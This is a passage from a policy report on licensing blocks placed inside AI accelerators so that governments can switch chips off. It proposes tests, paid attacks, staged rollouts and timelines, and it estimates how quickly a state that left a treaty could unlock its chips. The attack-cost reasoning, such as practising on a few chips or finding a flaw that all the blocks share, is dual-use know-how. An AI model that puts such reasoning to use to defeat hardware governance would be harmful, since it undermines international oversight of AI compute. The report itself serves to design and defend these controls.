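O'Gara and colleagues define "tamper-evident" to mean that an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply. Scattered security blocks don't meet that definition on their own, because although editing the circuits from the back of the die would leave marks, an inspector would have to take the accelerator apart to see them. The manufacturer would need to add a seal or an enclosure. Some attacks might also leave nothing to find. A forged license doesn't change the silicon, and a brief voltage disturbance may not either.

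#### A state that is willing to be caught

The workshop report calls a setting "openly adversarial" when attackers will spend heavily and don't care whether anyone finds out. A state that has left a treaty and expelled the inspectors would fit. It already expects the other parties to know, so the risk of leaving evidence won't deter it.

Evidence would still have been useful before the state left. While inspectors were visiting, the state couldn't edit the circuits of thousands of chips without a serious risk of discovery, so it would have to leave the treaty with most of its chips still locked. The other parties would have time to respond while it unlocked them.

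The amount of time depends on the speed of the attack. Even at one minute per edit, the fast case considered earlier, 190 ion beam machines would need about a year to unlock 10,000 chips. At that rate, unlocking 100,000 chips, roughly the number a leading developer uses for training according to the workshop report, would take ten years (own calculation). But a state could practice on a few chips without inspectors noticing they were missing. If it found a flaw that all the blocks shared, it could unlock all its chips soon after leaving.

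Ansari's standard is therefore too weak for this case. Testers should also estimate how many chips a state could unlock per month once it stopped hiding. If it could unlock nearly all of them, the evidence is of little use.

### Five tests

No single source sets out a full sequence of tests, so the one below combines proposals from several. The failure thresholds are original to this report.

| Test | What it would measure | What would count as failure | Who proposes it |
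|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated design | Whether blocks accept invalid licenses, and how much AI work a locked chip can do | Any invalid license accepted, or more than 1% of normal speed | The workshop report suggests a test platform; the rest is own inference |
| Layout in a real accelerator | Area, clock speed and the number of blocks on each path | An important path without several blocks, or a clock more than 1% slower | Petrie proposes the audit of paths; the rest is own inference |
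| Test chip | Random numbers and reliability across a range of temperatures and voltages | Repeated nonces, or one fault that opens or halts many blocks | Ansari calls for working prototypes; the rest is own inference |
| Paid independent attacks | The cost of unlocking each additional chip | A software-only method, or a cost below $100,000 per chip at scale | CNAS proposes paid attacks; repeating them on many chips is own inference |
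| Limited fleet | False halts, renewals and recovery from outages | More than one false halt per 1,000 chips per year, or chips that run without licenses | CNAS proposes a staged rollout; the rest is own inference |

The cheap tests come first because mistakes get more expensive to fix as development proceeds. Engineers can fix a flaw in a simulated design by editing a file, but fixing one in a finished chip requires making new silicon and repeating the later tests.

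#### Before there is a chip

Researchers could start the first test without a chipmaker's help. The workshop report suggests testing some protections on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure. A team could add blocks to an open accelerator design such as NVDLA, leave every block locked, and pay programmers to try to get useful AI work out of it. The 1% threshold matches the speed that RAND's licensing scheme would allow an unlicensed chip. An FPGA wouldn't show how hard it is to edit the finished accelerator, because the two have completely different physical layouts.

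The second test needs an accelerator's full layout, which companies keep secret. An open design could give early figures for area and timing, but only the real layout can show whether the blocks fit in the busiest parts of that chip and whether any path bypasses the blocks.

#### What a test chip can't show

A test chip would give the first chance to measure the random number generators and try inducing faults in real blocks, but it wouldn't show that false halts are rare enough. The earlier target allows each block one failure in ten million years of operation. To be 95% confident of meeting it, testers would need about 30 million block-years without a failure, which is equivalent to running 3,000 chips of 10,000 blocks each for a year (own calculation: 3 ÷ 10^-7 ÷ 10,000).

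Running a hundred test chips for a year would rule out only failure rates above three in a million, 30 times the target. Testers can speed up aging by running chips hot, but this may not reproduce every kind of fault. Most of the evidence on false halts would have to come from the fleet.

#### Paying attackers

CNAS wants the U.S. cybersecurity agency, CISA, to run programs in which experts attack the hardware and outsiders earn rewards for reporting flaws. It suggests starting with a public prize for finding weaknesses in the security features of today's AI chips. The prize could begin now and would give some idea of how well accelerators resist attacks by people who possess them.

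For security blocks, a single success or failure would be weak evidence. The $100,000 threshold is the most that Petrie's main adversary could spend per chip. If a team spends $5 million unlocking its first chip but $50,000 on its hundredth, the design has failed, because a project that unlocked 10,000 chips would mostly pay the lower price. The organizers should therefore give each team the full design and plenty of chips to practice on, and keep paying after the first success.

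Prizes alone might miss the best attacks. At $30,000 each, 10,000 unlocked chips would be worth $300 million (own calculation), so someone with a cheap method could earn far more by keeping it secret than by claiming a prize. Paying teams for their time, whether or not they succeed, would help. Even then, several failed attempts would show only that those teams couldn't unlock the chips with the money and time they had.

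#### A limited fleet

CNAS proposes relying on the mechanisms in easier settings first, then in harder ones, and making export licenses depend on a chip's security features. The first fleet to use the mechanisms should belong to an owner with spare computing capacity, because a design error could lock the chips permanently.

If 10,000 chips ran for a year and just met the target, about ten would halt by mistake. Sixteen or more false halts would be good evidence that the real rate was too high, since chips that just met the target would have that many only about 5% of the time (own calculation). The authorizer should also withhold licenses as a test, to find out whether every chip stops and how long the owner takes to restart them all.

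CNAS points out that governments could require security features in chips without using them immediately. That would be difficult with Petrie's blocks, because they need licenses from the first time the chip powers on. The authorizer could approve every request at first, but its service would have to be reliable from the first sale. A setting that kept the blocks inactive until governments wanted them would remove that requirement, but attackers could target the setting.

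### Prototypes and money

Most of the recent work has gone into enclosures and separate processors rather than scattered blocks. *Can hardware save us from software*, a forecast on LessWrong, reports that SFF and FLI gave about $4 million in November 2024 to projects on FlexHEG, the separate guarantee processor. A team demonstrated an early prototype that month, and the British research agency ARIA has also supported the work. But the forecast found no active FlexHEG projects by about the start of 2026, which it attributes to the high cost of hardware security and the lack of revenue from it.

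The forecast also mentions two startups. Tamper Sec is developing physical protection that owners can add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Either product could complement security blocks but would not show that the blocks work.

A U.S. military project is closer to a working gate on a commercial accelerator. The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a prototype, led by Northrop Grumman, that pairs an NVIDIA GPU with separate security hardware, which checks that the surroundings are safe before enabling the GPU to process critical data. But the hardware protects the owner's data from outsiders, so it doesn't have to resist the owner.

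Some grant money is available for related research. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* gives strong priority to projects that verify and enforce rules locally or without central control. Security blocks only partly fit this priority, because each block checks its license locally but a central authorizer issues the license.

Grants could pay for simulations and perhaps a small test chip. Putting the blocks into a commercial accelerator would take what Petrie calls "nontrivial support and work" from a leading chip designer, and NVIDIA opposes kill switches. CNAS suggests that the Commerce Department offer chipmakers better access to export markets in return for specific security features. This wouldn't cost public money, and a large foreign market could be worth far more to a chipmaker than the blocks would cost. However, the company would have to trust the government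 to keep its promise through years of development.

The LessWrong forecast gives a 50% chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware will be on sale before 2030, and about 15% if governments do nothing to encourage it. Its author says the estimates rest largely on intuition.

### How long would it take?

CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for wide deployment, a figure credited to the full CNAS report, and gives a total of six to eight years or more. The dates at the start of this section use the exact sum, 5.5 to eight years, and assume that work begins in January 2027.

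*Can hardware save us from software* uses a longer estimate from the same CNAS report, of four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. It subtracts a year for progress since 2024 and adds three to five years to replace the chips in major data centers. The total is six to 12 years, or 2033 to 2039 from the same starting date (own calculation). The two estimates differ mainly because protection against a state takes longer than protection that relies on inspections.

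It isn't clear how much testing either estimate includes. A year of paid attacks followed by a year with a limited fleet would take half of a four-year development period, and a serious flaw would add another round of manufacturing. AI might speed up the design work, as noted in the forecast. But it wouldn't shorten a year-long reliability trial by much, or make owners replace working chips sooner.

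Ansari also worries that governments can require off-switches in nearly all advanced chips only while a few companies make those chips. Ansari roughly estimates that this leverage will have eroded by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in an optimistic one. Even the fastest schedule would be too late in the pessimistic scenario.

### The chips already sold

By May 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a likely range of 2.7- to 4.1-fold for that annual growth.

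That growth may slow, since CNAS (2026) reports that companies see chip manufacturing capacity as the main limit on expansion. The table starts from the May 2026 total, assumes that every new chip has blocks once the development period ends, and does not account for chips wearing out (own calculation).

| Growth per year | Stock without blocks after 18 months of development | After four years of development | Share of all computing power two years after the change | Four years after |
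|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 120 million H100s | 2.4 billion | 9% | 0.8% |
| 2-fold | 57 million | 320 million | 25% | 6% |
| 1.5-fold | 37 million | 101 million | 44% | 20% |

Fast growth quickly makes the old chips a small share of the total, but it also leaves more of them. Even in the lowest case, the old chips are equivalent to 37 million H100s, and a group that got hold of 0.03% of them would have more computing power than the 10,000 chips that Petrie wants to protect. A small share is reassuring only if a dangerous project needs a large part of the world's computing power.

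Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. If every manufacturer switched to chips with off-switch blocks in mid-2028, the last chips without them would wear out between mid-2031 and mid-2034. If development took until January 2031, the last ones would wear out between January 2034 and January 2037 (own calculation). In practice, some manufacturers would switch later than others, and China's might not switch at all.

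Most of the old chips would also keep working until near the end of that period. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it would be less than a year old at the changeover. If chips lasted exactly three years, 72% of the old computing power would still be working two years after the changeover (own calculation: (1 − 1/3.3) ÷ (1 − 1/3.3³)).

Owners have little reason to retire older chips early. CNAS reports that renting an H100 costs more in 2026 than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than efficiency. Petrie and Aarne estimate that older chips would become uncompetitive in 2.7 to 3.9 years, but that may be too short while chips remain scarce.

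Governments could scrap the old chips, but at $30,000 per H100, replacing the computing power that existed in May 2026 would cost $600 billion (own calculation). A firmware license would be far cheaper but easier to defeat. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They add that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors would have to track the old chips until the chips stopped working, which could be well into the 2030s.
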